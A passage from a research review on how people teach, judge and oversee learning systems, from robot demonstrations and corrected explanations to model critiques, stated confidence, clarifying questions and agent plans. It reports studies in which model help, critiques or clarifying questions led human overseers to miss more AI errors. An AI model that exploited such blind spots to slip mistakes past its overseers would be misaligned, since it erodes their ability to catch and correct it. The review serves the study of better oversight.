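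An accurate signal can help people discover that their teaching is useless, but it may take them a while. In Huang and colleagues' online study, the learner that lacked a feature could never master the outer ring. Without a signal, people greatly overestimated what it had learned. With the signal, they judged it more accurately, but only after giving it significantly more examples than they did without it. A robot that could detect the missing feature and tell people about it would spare them those extra examples.

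### Training the teacher instead

A teacher can also learn in advance what makes a good demonstration. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, began with simulated demonstrations that all completed the task. A robot that learned to grasp objects from consistent demonstrations succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 10% when the demonstrations varied in path and 2.5% when they varied in grip angle or timing. Because every demonstration succeeds, the teacher cannot notice this problem by watching them.

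The researchers then recruited 20 novices and trained half of them. An augmented-reality headset showed the trainees a corridor to move through, the correct angle for the gripper and a bar that turned red if they moved too fast. They practised lifting a prism 90 times. The other ten practised just as much without this guidance. Everyone then gave new demonstrations without guidance, 30 for most tasks. A robot learned each task from scratch using each person's demonstrations.

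| Task | Robot's success rate with trained teachers | Robot's success rate with untrained teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before training | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after training | 91% | 25% |
| Placing two objects in a bowl in order, after training | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
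| Handling five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

After training, the trained group's advantage averaged 63 percentage points across the prism and the cube. It was smaller two months later, but the tasks were new and nobody had received a refresher. These effects are far larger than any found in the studies of gaze, displays or explanations, although the comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ.

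Ten other novices did the same amount of practice with a different headset system, which warned them about speed, collisions and positions the robot couldn't reach. Even with these warnings on during the final demonstrations, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time with the prism, 27% with the cube and never with the two objects. This doesn't show that training is better than displaying the learner's progress, because the warnings covered whether the robot could carry out a movement, not what it had learned.

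The untrained group practised without advice, so simply telling them to move the same way every time might have produced some of the gain. Consistency also helps with only some aspects of teaching. Dallas and colleagues found that robots often learn badly from redundant demonstrations that cover too few situations. Sun and colleagues' simulated demonstrations started from varied positions, and consistency referred to how the teacher moved from there. In the obstacle task, trained teachers demonstrated routes on both sides of the obstacle, and the robots learned to use both.

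Trained teachers know how a robot learns, but training doesn't show them what it has learned so far. Sun and colleagues had already worked out that 30 demonstrations were enough for their robot, and they gave every teacher that number. With an unfamiliar task, a trained teacher would still need some sign from the robot to know when to stop.

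## Showing a guess, its reasons and its confidence to the person who judges it

A system that learns to label pictures or documents can show its progress by guessing the label of each item before the teacher answers. It can also show its reasons or state how confident it is, and the teacher can then correct the guess, the reasons or both. People who judge the output of language models work in much the same way, except that their main task is to catch mistakes. In both cases, the person can check what the system shows but may also accept its answer without checking.

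### Correcting the reasons as well as the answer

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed "explanatory interactive learning", in which the teacher can correct a learner's reasons. Their method, CAIPI, repeats five steps:

1. The learner picks an unlabelled item, usually one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts a label and highlights the parts of the item that counted most towards the prediction, such as words in a document or pixels in an image.
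3. The teacher checks both the label and the highlighted parts.
4. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the teacher marks the parts that should not have counted.
5. The program turns these marks into extra training examples, and the learner trains again.

CAIPI finds the reasons with an existing technique called LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the item, records how the learner's prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

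The corrections matter most when the learner is right for the wrong reasons. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, give the example of a network that recognised horses by a source tag printed in the corner of the horse photographs. A teacher who sees only the guess would confirm "horse" and so strengthen the network's reliance on the tag. Showing the reasons as well lets the teacher mark the tag as irrelevant. CAIPI would then copy the photograph, scramble the tag in each copy and label them all "horse". Because the label stays the same while the tag changes, the tag becomes less useful for predicting the label.

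Teso and Kersting tested this on 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small patch in one corner. In the training pictures the patch's shade depended on the type of clothing, and in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a network relied on the patch and labelled 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. A program supplied the corrections and never missed an error, so these are the gains possible with perfect corrections.

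Correcting a model's reasons can lower its measured accuracy while making it more useful. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to detect a disease in sugar beet leaves with 99% accuracy on the test images. Its explanations showed that it often ignored the leaf and relied on the nutrient gel underneath, which differed between healthy and infected samples. A biologist judged that the background was never a good reason for a prediction, so the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for using anything outside the leaf.

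The corrected network scored 95%. But when the researchers replaced the background of the test images with the average values of whole images, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. With a different replacement, the original scored 81% and the corrected one 87%.

Real people's corrections are less exact than simulated ones. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 people saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a model had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. On average, their final box covered 76% of the correct area in one experiment and 78% in another. It covered 80% and 84% when the model's box was right, but only 69% when the model's box was wrong.

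This could be anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to a value the person has already seen. But part of the gap arises simply because someone who confirms a perfect box scores 100%, while someone who drags a box will rarely place it exactly. The model was fictitious, so the experiments don't show how much these corrections would have taught a real one.

### Anchoring on the learner's guess

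In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested how seeing a machine-learning model's guess and its reasons affects the labels people give. They asked 36 online workers to judge whether customers earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as occupation and marital status. Twelve people saw only these details, twelve also saw the model's guess, and twelve saw the guess with a bar chart of the features behind it. Everyone labelled 20 customers for a model that had barely started learning and 20 for one that had nearly finished. The model retrained after every label.

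| What people saw | Labels that matched the learner's guess (early, late) | Correct labels (early, late) | Change in the learner's accuracy, in percentage points (early, late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details only | 55.0%, 47.9% | 66.7%, 54.2% | +13.7, +0.1 |
| Details and guess | 58.3%, 55.8% | 62.1%, 58.8% | +11.7, +0.2 |
| Details, guess and reasons | 62.9%, 60.0% | 63.3%, 55.0% | +11.8, −0.2 |

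The learner improved by about the same amount in all three groups. But compared with showing the guess alone, adding reasons helped people who had done well in a practice round and harmed those who had done badly (p = .03). The people who had done badly also became more likely to accept wrong guesses. Someone who knows little about incomes can't easily tell a bad reason from a good one, so the chart may make the guess look better supported. Each group had only twelve people, so this finding needs repeating.

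The reasons did help people judge how much the learner had learned. People who saw them trusted the learner less when it was early in training and more when it was late in training, while seeing the guess alone had no such effect. A teacher could use the reasons to decide when to stop teaching.

People who saw the reasons also offered more varied advice. Ghai and colleagues collected 81 comments in which people asked for a feature to be given more or less weight, usually one feature at a time. But their learner was trained only on the labels, so people could see more of what was wrong than their feedback could change, as with the accept-or-reject answers in the scout game. CAIPI, by contrast, improves because it is trained on the corrected reasons.

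### Model-written critiques

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a rater who misses a mistake may reward it. One way to help raters is to show them a critique, a model-written comment that points out a possible flaw.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which contained a flaw that the writer had planted. People who saw eight model-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone. The summary's writer considered a similar share of the criticisms valid, 71% with help and 73% without. But people made more criticisms with help, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary.

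OpenAI then trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with contractors who had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT. They mainly deleted some of its comments, and less often added their own.

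McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. Some of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The critique could also have persuaded some people that a good answer was bad.

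These early studies measured how many flaws people found, and most of the help was criticism. More recent studies have tested how well people judge AI output more broadly, with less encouraging results. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they recognised a problem, they often left their own rating unchanged. They revised it in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one.

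Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that help from a model can make people worse at finding its mistakes. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions and plans that an AI agent might carry out. They counted the most common answer among three people as the human judgement. Some people worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help:

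- **Candidate answers:** Anthropic's Sonnet model suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. They appeared in random order, without the model's confidence.
- **Subtasks:** Google's Gemini divided the item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

The table groups the items by whether the same model, working separately, answered them correctly. The figures in the second column are calculated from other figures in the paper.

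| Help | Human accuracy where the model was right | Human accuracy where the model was wrong | Human accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (items sorted by Sonnet's answers) | about 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | about 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| None (items sorted by Gemini's answers) | about 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | about 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on the items the model got right and worse on those it got wrong. The loss matters more for oversight, since a person who is right only when the model is right catches none of its mistakes. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

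Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate answer was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test of detecting deception, and 16% in a test about values. The display did not show which answer the model preferred, so people were not just following its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer came with the most convincing reason.

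Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so part of the drop may be due to differences between the groups other than the help they received. The effect also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, while candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

Arguments for both sides worked better in an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The 192 participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers, and a version of GPT-4 got 75% of these questions right. Participants who read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it were more accurate on the questions it got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Those were only a quarter of the questions, so even a real improvement on them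 would have had a limited effect on average accuracy.

In a second study, people checked the model's answers by searching online, and some also had the model's guidance on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results, and found that people had probably done well because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

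### Trust and appropriate reliance

Reliance on a system is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, so that a person accepts the system's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. A message that makes people more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong, increases reliance without making it more appropriate.

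Suppose a person judges 100 answers, half of them wrong. Without explanations they accept 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Explanations raise both rates by 20 percentage points.

| | Right answers accepted (out of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (out of 50) | Correct judgements (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| With explanations | 40 | 30 | 60 |

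The person now relies on the system more and might well report trusting it more, but judges no better than before and lets through ten more errors.

The number of correct judgements can be misleading. If 80 of the 100 answers were right and the person accepted them at the same rates, explanations would raise correct judgements from 60 to 72, but the person would catch only 8 of the 20 errors, compared with 12 without explanations. Accepting every answer would have produced 80 correct judgements. Researchers therefore need to report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

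Experiments often find that explanations make people more likely to accept a system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. In a study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues (2021), described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), people who saw explanations were more likely to accept the recommendations, even wrong ones. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports the same tendency among people who classified images with a model's help. Explanations also made these participants less uncertain about their own answers.

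Trust can also rise without better understanding. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used a system with and without explanations, which came as pictures, rules or ordinary language. All three formats raised overall trust scores, with no significant difference between them. But the explanations did not raise people's ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was.

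An explanation can also lower trust when people can see that it is wrong. Teso and Kersting told 17 students the rule for classifying small black-and-white images, which depended on the two top corners, and showed them a machine learner's predictions in three sessions. The predictions were the same in each session, but the explanations differed. When there were no explanations, 35% of the students believed the learner had found the right rule. The share was 65% when the explanations eventually highlighted the correct corners, and 12% when they did not. Schramowski and colleagues found a similar loss of trust in a study of 106 people, even though the learner's predictions had become perfect.

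These students could quickly compare the highlighted pixels with a rule they already knew. People who judge a language model's answer usually have no such rule, so a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can look as good as an explanation of a right one. Explanations also don't always raise trust, since they left it unchanged in the scout game.

### Stating confidence

A system can tell people which answers to doubt by stating how confident it is, and the wording has a large effect on whether they rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". The rate also differed between similar phrases, from 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" to 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's".

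An AI system can improve people's judgement by saying when it is unsure. In a 2024 experiment reported in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some of its mistakes.

But doubt helps only if the system expresses it mainly when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% by chance. A person who followed these confidence statements closely would still accept many wrong answers and reject many right ones.

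Confidence can be more useful for deciding which answers a person should check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by a language model. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable judgements that agreed with the most common one. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Giving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

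This approach doesn't work everywhere. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for choosing between the human and the model in each case, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever was better alone.

### When checking is worth the effort

People may over-rely on a system for a sensible reason, which is that checking takes effort. Jain and colleagues cite research that treats over-reliance as a trade-off between costs and benefits. In a simple version, a person checks an answer if:

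effort of checking < chance that the answer is wrong × cost of missing the error

Suppose a person thinks one in five of a system's answers is wrong, and that each missed error wastes ten minutes. They then expect to lose two minutes on average by accepting an answer unchecked, so a five-minute check isn't worthwhile. If the system supplies a quotation that lets them check the answer in one minute, checking becomes worthwhile. But if it supplies a persuasive argument that lowers their estimate of error to one in twenty, they expect to lose only half a minute by accepting, and even the one-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

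This would explain why the same kind of message can help in one task and harm in another. People can check a box around a face at a glance, and a critique can direct a programmer to one line of code. But a chart of what determines someone's income is hard to check without already knowing a lot about incomes.

Jain and colleagues tested the difference by giving raters ten versions of help from the fact-checker. When the help included its verdict, reasoning and confidence, raters relied on it too much. When it included only search results and quotations, raters didn't have to find the evidence themselves but still had to reach their own verdict. They did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. Using this help for the low-confidence sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

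Another way to discourage people from accepting the system's answer too easily is to have them commit to their own before they see it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. It takes longer, since the person has to do the task unaided first.

The benefit also depends on what the person can add. Recchia and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear difference. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on those that involved creating something.

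As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the versions that revealed the fact-checker's judgement began to lower it. A company that tests its raters' tools only on beginners could therefore keep using tools that make experienced raters less accurate.

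## Clarifying questions from language-model assistants

When a request is unclear or incomplete, an assistant can ask a clarifying question before it answers. The question shows the user what information the assistant thinks is missing, and it implies that the assistant doesn't need to ask about anything else. Someone who wants help planning a weekend in New York, and is asked only about hotels, may suppose that the assistant has all it needs for the rest of the trip.

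An assistant may not ask about everything it doesn't know. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) describes a programmer who pastes in an unfinished function with a note saying that it should fetch a user's data. The assistant asks which data the function should return and what should happen if the request fails. These questions show the programmer that it has understood the job, which is to write the missing code. An ordinary version of the same model just explained what the function was for. But the assistant doesn't ask which server to contact, and its code contains a placeholder address. The programmer answers only the first question, so the assistant also decides by itself how to handle a failed request.

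When an assistant doesn't ask about something, a user generally can't tell whether it knew the answer or never noticed that information was missing. An exception is a placeholder address, which a programmer will soon notice.

### Choosing what to ask

Darji and Lutellier's system decides separately whether to ask questions and what to ask. A small classifier rates how clear the request is on a four-point scale. If the request is unclear, a second model trained on about 10,000 artificial requests paired with suitable questions writes the questions. The classifier then rates the whole exchange, and the assistant answers once the request is clear enough or the exchange reaches a limit. The second model learns to write questions that resemble good ones, but the training doesn't measure whether the answers improve the result.

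Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, train an assistant on the result itself. They define the value of a question as the improvement its answer should bring:

value of a question = expected value of the best result after the answer − expected value of the best result now

Suppose someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, to use in a furniture catalogue. The table could be oak or walnut and the food could be pancakes or cereal, and the assistant considers each option equally likely. Getting the table right is worth 8 points to the user, and getting the food right is worth 2. If the assistant guesses both, it can expect 5 points. Asking about the table raises this to 9, a gain of 4, while asking about the food raises it to 6, a gain of 1. Each answer gives one bit of information, so the two questions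 would score the same under a rule that measured only information, like the one behind the robots' informative questions.

An assistant can't calculate these values for real requests, because it doesn't know what the user cares about. Pranav M R and colleagues therefore let it learn from practice conversations in which the training program knows what is missing:

1. A language model splits a very detailed description of a photograph into separate details, such as the colour of a car. The program hides between 1 and 15 of them, and a model turns the rest into a short request.
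2. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. Another language model plays the user, with access to the full description but with instructions to answer only what the assistant asks.
3. The assistant writes a complete description for an image generator.
4. A judge model checks how many of the hidden details the new description contains. The share recovered is the assistant's reward.
5. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request. Training makes its behaviour in the above-average attempts more likely and its behaviour in the others less likely.

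Comparing attempts at the same request removes most of the credit for lucky guesses. If a hidden detail is easy to guess, most attempts will include it, so it raises the average along with the individual scores. An attempt scores above the average only if its questions uncovered something the others missed.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With simulated users who answered every question, it recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it had to write the description without asking anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after, so the improvement came from its questions.

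Seventy-six people then tried both versions over 456 rounds. In each round, they saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wanted, up to 15. The program measured how similar the results were to the photograph and its full description, on a scale where identical items score 1.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
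|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Duration | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in the text's similarity to the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |

The trained assistant roughly doubled the gains while asking far fewer questions. But its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. The trained assistant had no clear advantage in rounds where people answered one question or none, which again suggests that its advantage came from the exchange itself.

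This is good evidence that better questions can get better information from people. It doesn't show that people understood the assistant better, since a well-chosen question can get a missing detail from someone who has no idea what the assistant believes. Participants could also see the photograph throughout, so they always had a right answer to give. A user who is still deciding what they want may find the same questions much harder.

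In the study with people, the assistant kept asking questions until the participant ended the round, so the study did not test how well it could decide when to stop, only what to ask. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop in the simulations, they generally stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

More questions don't always help, though. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a model trained to ask questions about software tasks that are both relevant and possible for the user to answer. With simulated users, it performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The researchers found that performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions rose.

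### How often assistants ask

Most language models have tended to guess when a request leaves out something they need to know. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 500 requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information. Another model marked each reply out of 10, with deductions such as 4 points if the questions missed the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. These scores reflect the quality of the questions, so a score of 62% doesn't mean that the model asked in 62% of cases.

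The habit can also be fragile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 66.9%, but almost any addition to the request lowered its score, including an instruction to act as a helpful assistant.

*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) suggests that the problem remains. When researchers removed the thing that a question referred to, the five models tested asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time, with little difference between them. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question, 97 answers went from right to wrong, and only 20 went from wrong to right.

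Agents that carry out long tasks vary much more. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 workplace tasks with incomplete instructions and could ask the user questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average almost halfway through the work or later, by which time an agent may already have done a good deal of work based on a wrong guess. Developers have since released newer models, so the figures are better evidence of how widely agents differ than of how any current product behaves.

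Agents that ask many questions can still ask poor ones. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks for that comparison, used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 48% of the runs they went on to fail, compared with 26% overall.

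Researchers also have to decide what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only explicit requests to the user for information, approval or permission, and excludes doubts that appear only in the model's private reasoning. This rule is sensible for studying communication, because users can't respond to doubts they never see.

Developers' published guidance leaves much of the decision about when to ask to the model. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such errors, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, also lists a guideline that assistants should state their assumptions.

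OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that receives an ambiguous request should cover every reading if it can, and should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Covering every reading saves the user a question, but it's easier with a written answer than with an action such as deleting files. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

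Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of real interactions, including sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude stopped to ask the user something in 16.4% of its turns on the hardest goals, and people interrupted it in 7.1%. A second summary, Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, gives the most common reasons for stopping. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops, gathered diagnostic information in 21%, and sought to clarify a vague request in 13%. Most stops therefore had little to do with unclear wording, and the largest group resembles proposals more than requests for missing details.

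These figures don't show how often Claude should have asked, because nobody knows how many turns called for a question. In a summary reproduced by the investment society CFA UK, Anthropic calls these stops to ask questions an important form of oversight. How much oversight they provide depends partly on whether people keep checking the agent's work after answering.

### What people check after answering

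Even when a user answers a clarifying question well, the assistant may still give a poor reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that two small models quickly got better with training at choosing whether to ask or answer, but still struggled to answer well after the user had replied. So the user still needs to check the result.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clarifying questions affect this checking. Each of its 180 participants, half of whom received questions, made three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, planning a trip to New York or finding a flat in Chicago. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the request left open. For instance, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week but could either fit it themselves or have someone else do it.

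The experiment then went as follows:

1. Each person read the requirements, which stayed on the screen, and sent a prewritten request to the assistant.
2. In the question group, the assistant asked about the person's preferences in two of the three parts. In the other group, it asked nothing.
3. The assistant gave a prepared reply of about 200 words, with a paragraph on each part. It followed the preferences people had stated and chose at random where it hadn't asked.
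4. The person either accepted the reply unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted to change and wrote what they would ask for.

One of the three replies met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, the lock might arrive in two weeks, missing the one-week deadline. People could find the fault by comparing the reply with the list of requirements beside it, as the instructions told them to do.

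| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies in which the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

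Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for naming the fault (p = .14). General trust in the assistant didn't differ between the groups, although 81% of the people who received questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final reply more.

Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and faulty replies, as it often does when a system explains its recommendations. But some of the increase is a real benefit. People who received no questions got a randomly chosen option in every part, and they asked for changes because of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% in the question group. Some of them will have rejected a faulty reply because they disliked an option, without noticing the fault. The rise from 39% to 52% therefore overstates how many more errors people missed.

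The question group also did worse on two stricter measures. They named fewer of the faults, and they left the faulty paragraph itself unmarked 66% of the time, compared with 57% in the other group. Neither difference is significant, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that clarifying questions make people miss more errors overall.

The evidence is stronger on where people missed faults. Within the question group, people accepted 60% of the replies with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, but only 43% of those with a fault in a part it had not asked about (p = .019). They named the fault in 23% of the first kind and 37% of the second (also p = .019), while people who received no questions named it in 38%. So compared with people who received no questions, the question group was worse at finding faults only in the parts they had discussed with the assistant.

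The shorter reviews are harder to interpret. People in the question group had thought about two of the three parts before the reply appeared, so they could read it faster without being less careful. They were also faster on replies that contained no fault.

People sometimes accepted a paragraph even after noticing its fault. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each fault and asked people whether they had noticed it. In cases where people said they had, they accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. These reports rely on memory, and some people may have claimed to notice more than they did.

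### Why people feel the matter is settled

Zheng and colleagues interpret the result through conversational grounding, a theory of how people establish that they understand each other well enough to continue a conversation. A question, an answer and an acknowledgement give both people evidence of that understanding. If a customer tells a shop assistant they want to fit a lock themselves, and the assistant brings out a lock made for that, the customer will probably conclude that the assistant understood.

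In the experiment, the same evidence could mislead people. When the assistant recommended a lock they could fit themselves, people correctly concluded that it knew what they wanted. Many then seem to have assumed that the rest of the reply was right too, although the recommendation gave no indication of whether the assistant had checked the delivery date.

Other answers fit this account. People who received questions felt that the assistant better understood what mattered to them (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9), and they reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of. Their general trust hadn't changed, so they apparently felt this particular task was better taken care of without thinking more highly of the assistant.

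Personalisation could explain much of this too. The paragraphs on the parts the assistant had asked about always matched the person's stated preference, while the remaining paragraph matched it only by chance. People may skim paragraphs that suit them and read the others more closely. Zheng and colleagues think both effects contributed, but their design can't separate them. A study could do so by collecting everyone's preferences on a form in advance and personalising every reply, but having the assistant ask only half of the people about their preferences again.

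The experiment also had low stakes, since nobody had to live in the flat or pay for the lock. The researchers promised a bonus of £0.20 for careful answers but never mentioned errors, so participants had little reason to search for them. With real money at stake, participants might check more carefully, regardless of whether the assistant had asked them anything.

The results may not extend to other kinds of error. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main study. People may already miss factual errors so often that clarifying questions can hardly make them miss more. The assistant's replies were also scripted, so users could not object to a plan and have the assistant correct it.

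### Keeping the benefit of the questions

Zheng and colleagues suggested several remedies but tested none. One is for the assistant to show what the exchange has settled and what it hasn't. It could put each requirement beside what the plan provides, such as "installation within one week" next to "delivery in two weeks". This should make checking much quicker, since the user wouldn't have to search a paragraph for the date. But an assistant that has overlooked the deadline may also say that the plan meets it, so it would be safer to show the two facts and let the user judge. The fact-checking raters at Google DeepMind did better with that kind of help, though they hadn't answered any clarifying questions first.

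Listing assumptions, as OpenAI's guideline recommends, tells the user which gaps the assistant filled without asking, such as the programmer's server address. It would not have exposed the late delivery, because the assistant already had the deadline and didn't need to assume one. It also can't reveal a gap that the assistant hasn't noticed. Zheng and colleagues point out that simply marking a topic as "covered" could do harm, because it would strengthen the impression that nobody needs to look at it again.

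Links to sources would not have helped either. Every paragraph in the experiment had one, and the paragraphs reported their sources accurately. The problem was that the plan conflicted with the requirement, so following the link would only have confirmed that delivery took two weeks.

The assistant could instead do more of the checking itself. It can identify which parts of a reply depend on the user's answers, and people found the fewest faults in those parts, so it could compare them with the requirements a second time before replying. This adds no work for the user, but it helps only if the second check catches what the first attempt missed.

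Another remedy is to ask the user a further question after the reply, such as whether the installation date meets their deadline. This remedy has the most support from earlier research. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which making people think before accepting a system's advice reduced over-reliance, and one in which AI-written questions helped people recognise flawed claims. In none of these experiments had the system first asked clarifying questions, and people tended to dislike the extra thinking. Adding such a question to every reply could easily lose the satisfaction gained by the clarifying questions, so Zheng and colleagues recommend asking one only where a mistake would matter.

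## Plans that AI agents submit for approval

A clarifying question asks about one missing detail. Before starting a long task, an agent can instead show the user its whole plan and wait for approval. These plans resemble the robot scouts' proposals, but they are written in words, so the user doesn't have to work out the agent's aims from a route on a map.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI is an interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe how it works:

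1. The user types a task, and the agent lists the steps it intends to take.
2. The user can edit the list before the agent starts.
3. The agent carries out the steps and adds each action to a written record, with summaries and screenshots. The user can watch, or take over the browser.
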